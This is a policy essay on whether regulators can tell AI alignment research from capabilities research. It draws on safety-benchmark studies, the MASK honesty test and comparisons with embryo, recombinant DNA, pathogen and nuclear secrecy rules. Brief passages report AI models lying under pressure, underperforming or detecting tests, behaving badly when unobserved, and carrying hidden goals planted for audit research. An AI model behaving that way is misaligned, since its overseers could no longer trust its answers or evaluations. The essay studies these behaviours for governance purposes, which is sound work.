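Alignment researchers also disagree about which effects are good. Yudkowsky considers most existing alignment research useless or harmful, while Paul Christiano, who helped develop human feedback training, has defended that work. An official who classified research by its effect would have to take a side on how hard alignment is, which a category rule was supposed to let her avoid.

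Ngo's third reason is that most machine learning research is neither alignment nor capabilities research. It improves performance at a narrow task, such as spotting faulty parts in a factory, and is unlikely to help with much else. He calls this applications research. An official who had to classify all research as either alignment or capabilities would misclassify most of it.

Researchers can also justify almost any conclusion about their own work, and they tend to conclude that it does good. A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* observes that most of the ways a project could help alignment haven't happened yet, so a researcher can argue that it does good on balance or that it does harm.

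Soares thinks alignment research tends to advance capabilities in general, not just in a few projects. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, he predicts that anyone who understood in detail how a language model works would find an inefficient tangle of coincidences and makeshift solutions. Researchers would have to understand this tangle and sort it out to aim the model at a chosen goal. Sorting it out would also help the model reach correct conclusions faster and make fewer mistakes. He guesses that the first big gains in capability would come before the first big gains in alignment, because it is easier to see that a network is doing something stupid than to see what it is ultimately aiming at. Alignment researchers would then always be behind, since someone nearby could use each of their insights to build a stronger system.

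Soares also applies this to AI that does alignment research, and expects such systems to be useful for capabilities work long before they can help with alignment. One reason, a commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests, is that capabilities research may be easier to automate, because capabilities researchers can recover from a failure and try again, while a failure in alignment may be permanent.

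These are predictions, and Soares allows for exceptions. The system might be simple and well designed, or an AI might already have removed its own inefficiencies while still pursuing the wrong goal. Human feedback training fits his account well. But detecting a network's lies takes much less understanding than rebuilding the network, and a lie detector might not show anyone how to make the model more capable. His argument is strongest for the ambitious interpretability that he thinks alignment needs.

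### How closely safety scores follow capability

If nobody can reliably predict the effects of research, an official might measure them afterwards. Ren and colleagues tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than general capability.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medical questions and common sense. A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others. Using principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, they found the weighted combination of scores that captured the most variation between models, about 71% of it. They called each model's result on this combination its capabilities score.

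They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation. With no ties, this is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)],

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 100%, and exactly opposite rankings give −100%. On average, the capability benchmarks had a correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark with a figure that high is hard to tell apart from one more capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. In the results below, a higher score always means a safer model.

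| Benchmark | What a good score requires | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages (used in research on supervising strong AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
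| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks closely followed models' capability. The properties these benchmarks measure may still matter, but if a property improves whenever models become more capable, researchers who care about safety could work on one that doesn't.

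An official could not have guessed the results from the benchmarks' names. ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI both concern morality, but a capable model is better at recognising a moral consideration and no better at acting on it. Even the formula matters. Researchers often measure how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy with the Brier score, which in effect adds two quantities:

Brier score = calibration error + refinement.

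The calibration error is the average squared gap between how confident the model is and how often it is right. Refinement is the average of *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is how often the model is right. Lower is better for both. A model that is right 60% of the time and always 60% confident has no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.24. One that is right 95% of the time and always 95% confident also has no calibration error, and its Brier score is lower, about 0.05, only because it is more accurate. Among language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure based only on calibration error.

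A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark measures safety, since random scores would also correlate weakly with capability. And all these models date from 2024 or earlier. Two 2026 studies used larger or newer sets of models, and their results were more complicated.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of which were supposed to measure safety. Benchmarks with the same safety label often ranked the models quite differently. Some that were meant to measure ethics or bias agreed more closely with capability benchmarks than with each other. For example, one widely used bias test tells the model that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons poorly. Scores on this test followed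 scores on reasoning benchmarks more closely than scores on other bias benchmarks. This is often the only bias test companies report when they release a model.

Refusal was the clearest exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and neither tendency simply reflected how capable the model was. Desai and colleagues found the same general patterns among models released before and after October 2024.

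*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four safety benchmarks for AI agents, using up to 22 models. In one benchmark, a model reads records of what agents did and judges whether each record is unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five real models that could tell some safe records from unsafe ones. The benchmark's correlation with a general knowledge test, used as a measure of capability, was 0.71 if the score counted both kinds of record equally, but 0.16 if it counted only the safe ones. The second correlation had been 0.85 when the researchers had tested only nine models, so an official should be wary if a company claims that a benchmark is independent of capability after testing only a handful of models.

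More capable agents may be more dangerous in some respects. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that these agents are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own.

An official could use these methods by requiring a team to apply its technique to one model and report the safety and capability scores before and after, rather than by comparing different companies' models. A technique that improved the safety scores but not the capability scores would have a good claim to be safety research. Removing a model's knowledge of biological weapons is about the easiest case, because it is meant to make the model less capable at something. But the official could use the comparison only after the team had done the experiment, and it would not show how others might later use the technique. It also would not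 help much with the failures that worry Ngo most, which are too rare to affect an average score and may occur mainly when a model predicts that it will not be detected.

### Fewer false answers

A model may give a false answer because it doesn't know the truth, or it may say something it doesn't believe. TruthfulQA, whose scores have an 81.2% correlation with general capabilities, mostly detects the first problem. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that separates the two.

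The researchers asked a model a factual question several times in a neutral way and treated its consistent answer as its belief. They then gave it a reason to say something else, for example by asking for a press statement on behalf of someone who would benefit from a different answer. If the model contradicted its earlier answer, they counted that as a lie, whether or not the earlier answer was true. They counted a model that stuck to a wrong answer as honest but inaccurate.

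Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (a correlation of 87.3%) but to be less honest (−59.9%). Newer models may behave differently, but the result still shows that two teams could both report fewer false answers when one had taught its model more facts and the other had stopped its model from contradicting its beliefs.

Policymakers could not tell these teams apart by their aims, since both wanted a more truthful model. They might not be able to do so by method either, because both teams could have used the same training procedure with different examples. They could distinguish the teams by the effect of their work, but only if someone has built a test like MASK and the work is finished. The MASK researchers also made models somewhat more honest by adjusting their internal signals, which suggests that at least some alignment properties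 can improve without a general gain in capability. Soares could fairly reply that a model that doesn't lie in a press statement is still far from a superhuman system with a goal that stays safe.

### Judging by the method

Ngo wants to keep the distinction but redraw it, mostly according to how researchers approach a problem. He asks whether they concentrate on a model's average behaviour or on the worst it might do, and whether they are trying to make something work, to study how models behave, or to understand the thinking behind the behaviour. Making models larger is at the capabilities extreme, since it is engineering aimed at average performance. The mathematical theory of agents, whose goal is to understand thinking well enough to rule out the worst cases, is at the alignment extreme. Human feedback training and the interpretability work that traces a network's computations fall in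 between, with interpretability nearer the alignment end.

This is useful advice for a researcher choosing a project, but an official would need to choose a cutoff on the scale, and Ngo accepts that placing each field on it is subjective. A commenter pointed out that researchers can study a network's internals and still find only that changing some setting improves performance. So an official couldn't exempt every team that studied a model's internals.

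An inspector could apply a cruder test much more reliably, by checking code and logs to see whether the team changed a model's weights.

A rule that restricted training and allowed everything else would often have results lawmakers didn't want. It would allow interpretability research on an existing model, even if the research showed how to build a more efficient one. It would restrict training on human feedback, which changes the model's weights, whether the developer wanted a safer model or a more useful one. A company could reduce false answers by giving its model a search engine but not by training it further. The rule would also let copies of an existing model do AI research day and night, because running a model isn't training it.

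That last gap is serious, and Scher suggests two ways to close it. Inspectors could use classifiers to read what AI systems on monitored chips are writing and pick out restricted research. But users might disguise such work, and the classifiers would have to distinguish alignment research from capabilities research, which people struggle to do. Alternatively, a treaty could prevent anyone from developing models that are good at AI research, for example by limiting computer code to 5% of the training data and requiring a low score on tests of AI research skill. Inspectors could check the code limit by sorting the data. Such a treaty would also prevent Larkfield from handing alignment research to its successor, a loss that MIRI's researchers would accept. They think handing over the research might work if companies were far more cautious than they are today, but they call it an irresponsible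 gamble because early systems may be too weak to solve alignment and more capable ones would be more dangerous to rely on.

### A line around general-purpose training

A government could restrict the training of general-purpose models, whatever the developer wants them for, instead of trying to separate alignment research from capabilities research. The official would then not need to ask whether Larkfield's successor was an alignment experiment.

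Tight limits on training would also weaken Soares's argument somewhat. He fears that someone nearby will use each alignment insight to build a stronger system. Under such limits, if an interpretability team discovered a more efficient network design, no one could lawfully use it at scale. But a secret project could still use it at once, and every company could use it when the limits ended.

The treaty would still allow many alignment experiments, because developers could use up to 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads. A model with 100 billion weights could therefore train on about 170 billion tokens. That is plenty for trying out human feedback, or for planting hidden goals and testing whether auditors can find them. A company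 that only wanted a more useful chatbot would have the same allowance, so inspectors would need to count the computation but not classify the experiment. Researchers would, however, lose the chance to test a scheme on a model much stronger than today's.

The official would still have to distinguish general-purpose models from narrow ones. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who wrote the 2024 essay on banning AGI, raised this when MIRI's researchers presented their treaty online. He was very happy to see a serious attempt at a ban, but summarised Article VIII as setting up a committee to decide what counts as AGI research. He wanted a category that would capture most of that research and still be politically acceptable. To start people thinking, he offered six tests, which he described as bad ideas:

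1. Researchers must declare a specific task, such as driving a car. Predicting text would be too broad.
2. Nobody may run searches through very rich spaces of possible algorithms, or greatly speed up existing ones.
3. Developers must show that their system depends on knowledge of its own field, by removing parts of it and seeing whether it fails.
4. A system is banned if other researchers can copy it into another field and it works well there.
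5. A system is banned if a team of testers can get it to do certain listed things.
6. Researchers must explain why their work is promising, and the reasons must be specific to their field.

An official could apply the first and last tests from the paperwork, but an applicant could also use the paperwork to get round them. Google's researchers, for example, could truthfully have declared translation as the task for the transformer. An expert would have to interpret the ban on rich searches, since training any large network is arguably a search through a vast number of possible programs. Testers could check for the listed abilities only after the system was built, and would face the usual difficulties with models that underperform or detect that they are being tested.

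Removing parts and copying the system are more promising tests, because an independent laboratory could do both on a small scale and report results an official could understand. The copying test would have caught the transformer, which works on images and proteins as well as language. But if "system" included the training code, the test would ban most of modern machine learning, because the basic procedure for training networks works in almost every field. If it meant only the finished model, a developer could pass with a narrow model built by a very general method. A sensible rule might combine a declared task with a copying test on any new training method, though it would stop some harmless work.

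Benson-Tilsen worried as much about the committee as about the tests. A committee that had gone wrong could easily pretend to have drawn a good boundary, and he thought this was likely because so many people would press it to allow more. The draft gives them a way to do so by letting researchers and organisations, as well as governments, ask the Research Controls division to change the definition of restricted research. Larkfield could do human feedback training on a larger model without breaking the rule if it persuaded the division that the training was safety work.

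One of the treaty's authors replied that they did not have good answers about the details of Article VIII and would quite likely spend a couple of months on them. Scher's 2026 paper still left those details open. Scher also acknowledged in a talk about the treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that inspectors would find it hard to tell harmless AI activities from dangerous ones.

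An inspector could enforce a limit on general-purpose training without deciding whether a project was alignment research or capabilities research. But anyone granting exemptions would have to decide, and companies would lobby them. Benson-Tilsen asked whether anyone knew of a body that had done a good job of working out an unclear policy under strong pressure, and the reply included no examples.

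## How category rules have worked in other sciences

Governments have restricted types of research before, and some of the rules have lasted for decades. *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* mentions recombinant DNA, cloning and gain-of-function research as possible models for AI, and MIRI's researchers also looked for precedents when they drafted their treaty. Embryo research and nuclear weapons science are two more examples. In each field, the people who wrote the rules described the restricted work in advance, and other people had to classify cases nobody had foreseen.

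### Fourteen days

In 1982, four years after the birth of the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation, the British government asked a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock how the law should treat human embryos. People disagreed about an embryo's moral worth, so more biological expertise could not have settled the question. In 1984 the committee recommended allowing research on embryos for 14 days after fertilisation and banning it after that, and Britain made this limit law in 1990. An American advisory board had suggested the same limit in 1979, according to the Baker Institute's *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies*, but the United States never made it law.

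The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025) explains that the committee considered when an embryo might feel pain and when it becomes a single individual. At about 14 days a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, and after that the embryo can rarely still split into twins. The committee did not think embryos suddenly acquire moral status on that day.

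Warnock preferred a limit in days because "everyone can count up to 14", as BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes her, and because everyone can keep and examine records. Inspectors would have needed training to look for the primitive streak itself. The 1990 Act mentions the streak but presumes that it has appeared by the end of day 14. The committee had a developmental biologist, Anne McLaren, to help it choose the limit, but an inspector can enforce it by reading a laboratory's records.

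The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses the research, still needs scientific advice. Because of the limit, it does not have to decide how long each experiment may continue. But before it licenses a project, it must decide whether the work requires human embryos and serves one of the purposes listed in the Act.

The limit also depended on the definition of an embryo, which counting days could not settle. The Act's definition referred to fertilisation, but cloning puts the nucleus of a body cell into an egg without fertilisation. An anti-abortion group argued in court that the Act therefore did not cover cloned embryos, and in November 2001 a High Court judge agreed. Until the Court of Appeal reversed the ruling two months later, British law set no limit on how long a laboratory could grow a cloned embryo. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, confirmed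 in 2003 that the Act applied.

Researchers have since learned to grow stem cells into structures that resemble early embryos, and the 14-day limit doesn't cover these either. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics asks whether it is consistent to forbid an experiment on an embryo but allow it on something very similar.

The 14-day limit stopped almost nobody for its first 26 years. When Parliament adopted it, laboratories could keep embryos alive for only five or six days. In 2016 two teams managed nearly 14, and scientists soon began asking for more time. Greely (2022), in *The 14-Day Embryo Rule*, proposed a limit of about four or five weeks, since researchers can more easily obtain tissue from miscarriages and abortions after that. The HFEA has recommended letting researchers apply, case by case, to continue for up to 28 days (Progress Educational Trust, *UK regulator recommends extending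 human embryo research limit to 28 days*).

In December the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) recommended a maximum of 30 days. Anyone who wanted to go beyond day 14 would have to justify a time limit for each project, and the HFEA would approve and monitor it. Parliament would keep a fixed limit that is easy to check, but officials would judge the merits of research in the 16 days before it. According to *伦理机构建议英国放宽人类胚胎体外培养限制至30天* (许, 2026), the council's working group also considered 56 days but found less public support. Ben Hurlbut, a bioethicist quoted in the same report, objects that useful discoveries don't justify removing an ethical boundary. Society also forbids some experiments on consenting adults that would certainly produce medical knowledge.

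An AI inspector could check a limit on training computation from records in much the same way. But a 14-day-old embryo is at the same stage today as in 1990, whereas a given amount of computation produces a more capable model every year. Embryologists also accepted a limit that didn't restrict their work at first, while AI companies had already exceeded MIRI's ceiling many times when MIRI proposed it.

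### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. Nobody knew whether a harmless gut bacterium might become dangerous if it carried, for example, genes from a tumour virus. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists to postpone certain experiments. The following February about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated danger, but that a few experiments should wait.

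The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, turned this agreement into detailed guidelines in 1976. The guidelines sorted experiments largely by where the DNA came from and which organism would carry it. For example, copying random pieces of monkey DNA in bacteria required stricter containment than copying frog DNA, because monkey DNA seemed more likely to include something harmful to people. Laboratories ranged from P1, an ordinary room where staff followed good working habits, to P4, a sealed facility. Riskier experiments also required weakened bacteria that would probably die outside the laboratory. NIH forbade a few experiments, such as copying the genes for the most potent toxins.

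A local biosafety committee could classify most projects by looking them up. A national panel, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, advised NIH on unclear cases and on changes to the tiers. Its scientists had to make many predictions, but only once for each type of experiment rather than for each applicant.

Many of their predictions were too pessimistic. NIH scientists tested one of the main fears by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposing mice to them. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. From 1978 NIH relaxed the tiers as such evidence accumulated, and within a few years it had exempted most experiments. It didn't have to wait for Congress, because the tiers were in guidelines and not in a statute.

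One city asked laypeople to judge the science directly. In 1976 Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped Harvard from doing the riskier recombinant DNA experiments while a board of local residents, none of them molecular biologists, studied them. The board heard from scientists on both sides for several months, then unanimously recommended letting the work proceed with some extra safeguards. Their decision looks sound in hindsight. But they were judging whether known precautions would contain bacteria, and scientists could probably have discovered a mistake through a small accident.

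The current guidelines still contain tests that a committee can apply without predicting much. For example, growing more than ten litres of a modified organism generally requires the committee's approval first. But the guidelines cover a technique, so dangerous work could fall outside them. They would not apply to a laboratory that studied a deadly natural virus without altering its genes, though they might apply to one that altered a harmless organism.

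NIH now wants to stop using the technique to decide which research its policy covers. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a policy for all biohazards that would also remove paperwork for low-risk research. A comparison published by NIH (2026) shows the new policy would cover natural agents that cause human disease, as well as toxins and prions (misfolded proteins that can cause disease), if the work carries a known or potential risk to human health. This would close the gap, but committees would more often have to judge whether a risk exists.

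NIH enforced its tiers mainly through funding. Institutions that received NIH money for recombinant DNA research had to follow the guidelines even in their privately funded projects. The Center for Health Security (2023) notes that NIH encourages institutions it doesn't fund to follow them. The threat of losing grants would have little effect on a company like Larkfield, which pays for its own research.

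### Pathogens on a list

An inspector can apply a list of names even more easily than a table of experiments. In 1996 Congress told the health department to list biological agents that could threaten public safety, known as select agents. After someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001, Congress restricted who could possess the listed agents and required laboratories to register.

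The list made some violations easy to prove. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* describes a graduate student at the University of Connecticut who kept anthrax samples that he should have destroyed. He faced prison and large fines, and nobody had to show that he planned to hurt anyone. The list also has gaps. According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, its rules for synthetic DNA generally apply only to whole genomes, so someone could order dangerous fragments without breaking the rules.

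In 2010, Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published a study of how the laws affected research. They counted papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002 and used *Klebsiella*, a bacterium that the laws did not restrict, as a comparison. The total number of papers on the restricted agents rose and more organisations joined the work, but the government had also greatly increased funding. Researchers published about 17 anthrax papers for every $1 million before 2002 and three afterwards, according to The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon researchers show that the USA PATRIOT Act* gives the overall increase in cost per paper as roughly two- to fivefold.

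The laws probably explain only part of this rise. A sudden increase in funding often pays for new buildings and inexperienced teams, which don't produce papers quickly. A paper count also can't show whether the rules prevented an attack. Still, the study suggests that a category rule can burden research without banning it, since scientists could continue the work but had to spend more time and money on permission and security.

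### Pathogens by what an experiment might do

A list of pathogens doesn't identify which experiments would make one of them more dangerous. In 2011 two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. American government advisers first recommended publishing the papers without some details, as Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) recounts, but they eventually allowed full publication. The dispute drew attention to gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities.

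In October 2014 the White House paused funding for experiments that officials could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. The pause did not apply to testing natural viruses unless the tests were likely to have the same effect, and agencies could exempt urgent work. NIH stopped 21 projects and later let ten resume. Some of the ten adapted the MERS virus to mice so that scientists could test treatments, which is literally a gain of function but not what most critics feared.

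A review system replaced the pause in 2017. Funding agencies had to flag proposed research that might create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen, and a panel in the health department weighed the risks against the benefits. Critics told Zimmer and Mueller (2022) that the reviews were largely secret and covered only government-funded research.

In 2022, an experiment at Boston University showed how hard it can be to classify research on viruses. Scientists put the spike protein of the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus onto the original strain. The hybrid killed 80% of the infected mice, more than Omicron did but fewer than the original strain. A reviewer would therefore have called it an enhanced virus only if they compared it with Omicron. NIH rebuked the university for not asking permission first, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022).

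In 2024 the White House published a broader and more detailed policy, although Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that it was narrower than an earlier proposal. Researchers would first classify their own projects, then notify the agency that funded them. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long called for stricter controls, gave the policy an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024) and called it "a lot clearer and more specific" than the old guidance.

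Agencies were due to start applying the policy on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and told the government to write another policy. The government stopped 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Scientists objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. The government missed its deadline for the new policy and approved it in July 2026.

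*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that could have any of seven outcomes, which include making an agent more harmful or easier to spread, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct one. The ban covers an experiment only if it seeks, achieves or has "a substantial risk" of achieving such an outcome, and could also have significant negative consequences for society. Under the policy, reviewers should weigh these consequences against the benefits of developing medicines. So although the ban is defined by type of research, deciding whether it covers a project requires much of the work of reviewing that project on its merits.

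The lead scientist classifies the project, a university committee helps assess the risks, the funding agency checks the classification, and an independent federal board reviews doubtful cases. The board may also audit up to a quarter of the projects that scientists have declared harmless. A scientist who fails to notice that a project has become dangerous can lose federal funding for up to five years. This gives universities a strong reason to report or abandon projects near the boundary, including harmless ones.

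ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the new policy a "single, clear standard" and describes the change as a move from a "list-based" to a "risk-based" approach. Lipsitch was less happy with it than with the 2024 version. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes him as saying that the ways officials might apply it "range from too permissive to too restrictive". His complaint is what one would expect from such a move, because a list can miss a dangerous experiment, but two inspectors who read it will usually agree on what it covers.

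CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November as the planned start date. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said that projects the agency had already flagged would stay paused until it had issued guidance and the independent board existed. Purely computational research, including software that designs new organisms, is generally exempt, but a White House group will monitor how scientists use AI in biology.

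### Secret from the start

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which covers information about designing and making nuclear weapons, producing the material for them, and using that material to generate energy. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because the law restricts it from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Only officials can release it. The Atomic Energy Commission decided what to release until the 1970s, and the Department of Energy does so now. Both have relied on scientists who understand weapons.

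Physicists kept some results secret before the law existed. Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish his measurement of how few neutrons graphite absorbs. German scientists, who had probably used impure graphite, concluded that graphite absorbed too many and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this delayed the German programme, but the case shows that keeping one small experiment secret can matter.

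The Commission later restricted information that was already public. In 1950 it made *Scientific American* destroy about 3,000 copies of an issue because of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe, who said the disputed passages contained nothing new. From the mid-1950s the government released a lot of information about reactors because it wanted companies to build power stations.

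The category's hardest test came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to publish an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had worked out the design from public sources and interviews, without access to secret documents. The government asked a federal judge, Robert Warren, to stop publication.

Applying the category was easy, since an article about the design of a hydrogen bomb plainly falls under Restricted Data. But the American constitution protects the press, so Warren also had to decide how much harm the article would do. Government scientists, including Bethe, swore that it could help other countries build the bomb. Scientists on the magazine's side swore that the ideas were already available. Warren wrote that mistakenly ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all",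 and he blocked the article. Six months later, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter from another amateur with much the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article.

Governments have controlled uranium and plutonium more successfully than ideas. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb from public sources. They produced a credible design in less than three years, but they could not have built it without plutonium. Making bomb material requires a reactor or a large enrichment plant, and inspectors can find traces of enriched uranium in dust wiped from equipment.

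A government that restricted AI chips and AI ideas would be copying both halves of this system. But good ideas keep reducing the computation that an AI model needs, while they can only modestly reduce the plutonium that a bomb needs, so a leaked idea would weaken controls on chips much more than controls on plutonium. American courts might also treat AI papers and code as protected speech, and a judge could then have to choose between experts, as Warren did.

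### Why some categories held

Officials most easily applied rules that specified a number or named what was restricted, and the restricted work left evidence that inspectors could find. Agreement among scientists and a permanent expert body helped officials apply the other rules. Large AI training runs meet about half of these conditions, and small experiments meet almost none.

| Restricted work | Number or list to check | Physical trace | Agreement among scientists | Standing expert body |
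|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo research after 14 days | Days | Embryos in licensed laboratories | Broad until about 2016 | HFEA |
| Recombinant DNA | Tiers of experiment | Modified organisms, containment rooms | Broad after Asilomar | National and local committees |
| Select agents | List of names | Samples | Mixed | Federal select agent programme |
| Gain-of-function research | None in the 2026 definition | Samples, though the danger may appear only afterwards | Poor | Several successive review panels |
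| Nuclear weapons knowledge | None | Little for ideas, strong for bomb material | Good in wartime, weaker later | Atomic Energy Commission, then Department of Energy |
| Large AI training runs | FLOP | Chips and electricity | Poor | None with power to classify research |
| Small AI experiments | None | Very little | Poor | None with power to classify research |

Agreement matters partly because scientists do much of the enforcement themselves. The teams that grew human embryos for nearly two weeks in 2016 stopped before the 14-day limit, and colleagues and journals would probably have shunned them if they hadn't. A norm can still fail. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos, against the advice of nearly every scientific body that had considered the question. A court sent him to prison, but only after the girls had been born.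 Punishment after the fact would be much less useful against someone who had built a superhuman AI.

People can accept a limit without agreeing on the reasons for it. Some supporters of the 14-day rule thought embryo research was barely tolerable, while others wanted as much of it as Parliament would allow. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* expresses a similar hope for AI, noting that people who don't fear misalignment may support a halt because they worry about unemployment or war. Strict rules can also be relaxed later. NIH started with cautious, tiered rules for recombinant DNA research and loosened them within a few years.

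NIH was able to relax its tiers because scientists could test the danger on mice in a sealed room. Nobody has a comparable way to test whether a superhuman AI would be safe, so an expert body for AI might have little evidence for moving research from one tier to another. It would also face companies with far more money at stake than molecular biologists had in 1976, when the biotechnology industry hardly existed.

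Research on better training methods most resembles gain-of-function work, because the danger depends on a result that nobody knows in advance. American officials have redefined that category four times since 2014, and they still rely on virologists to say which experiments belong in it. Virologists need a pathogen and a suitable laboratory, but many useful AI experiments need only a few chips, so an AI regulator would often have to depend on researchers to report their own work. The regulator would then have to find experts who could say where the work might lead.
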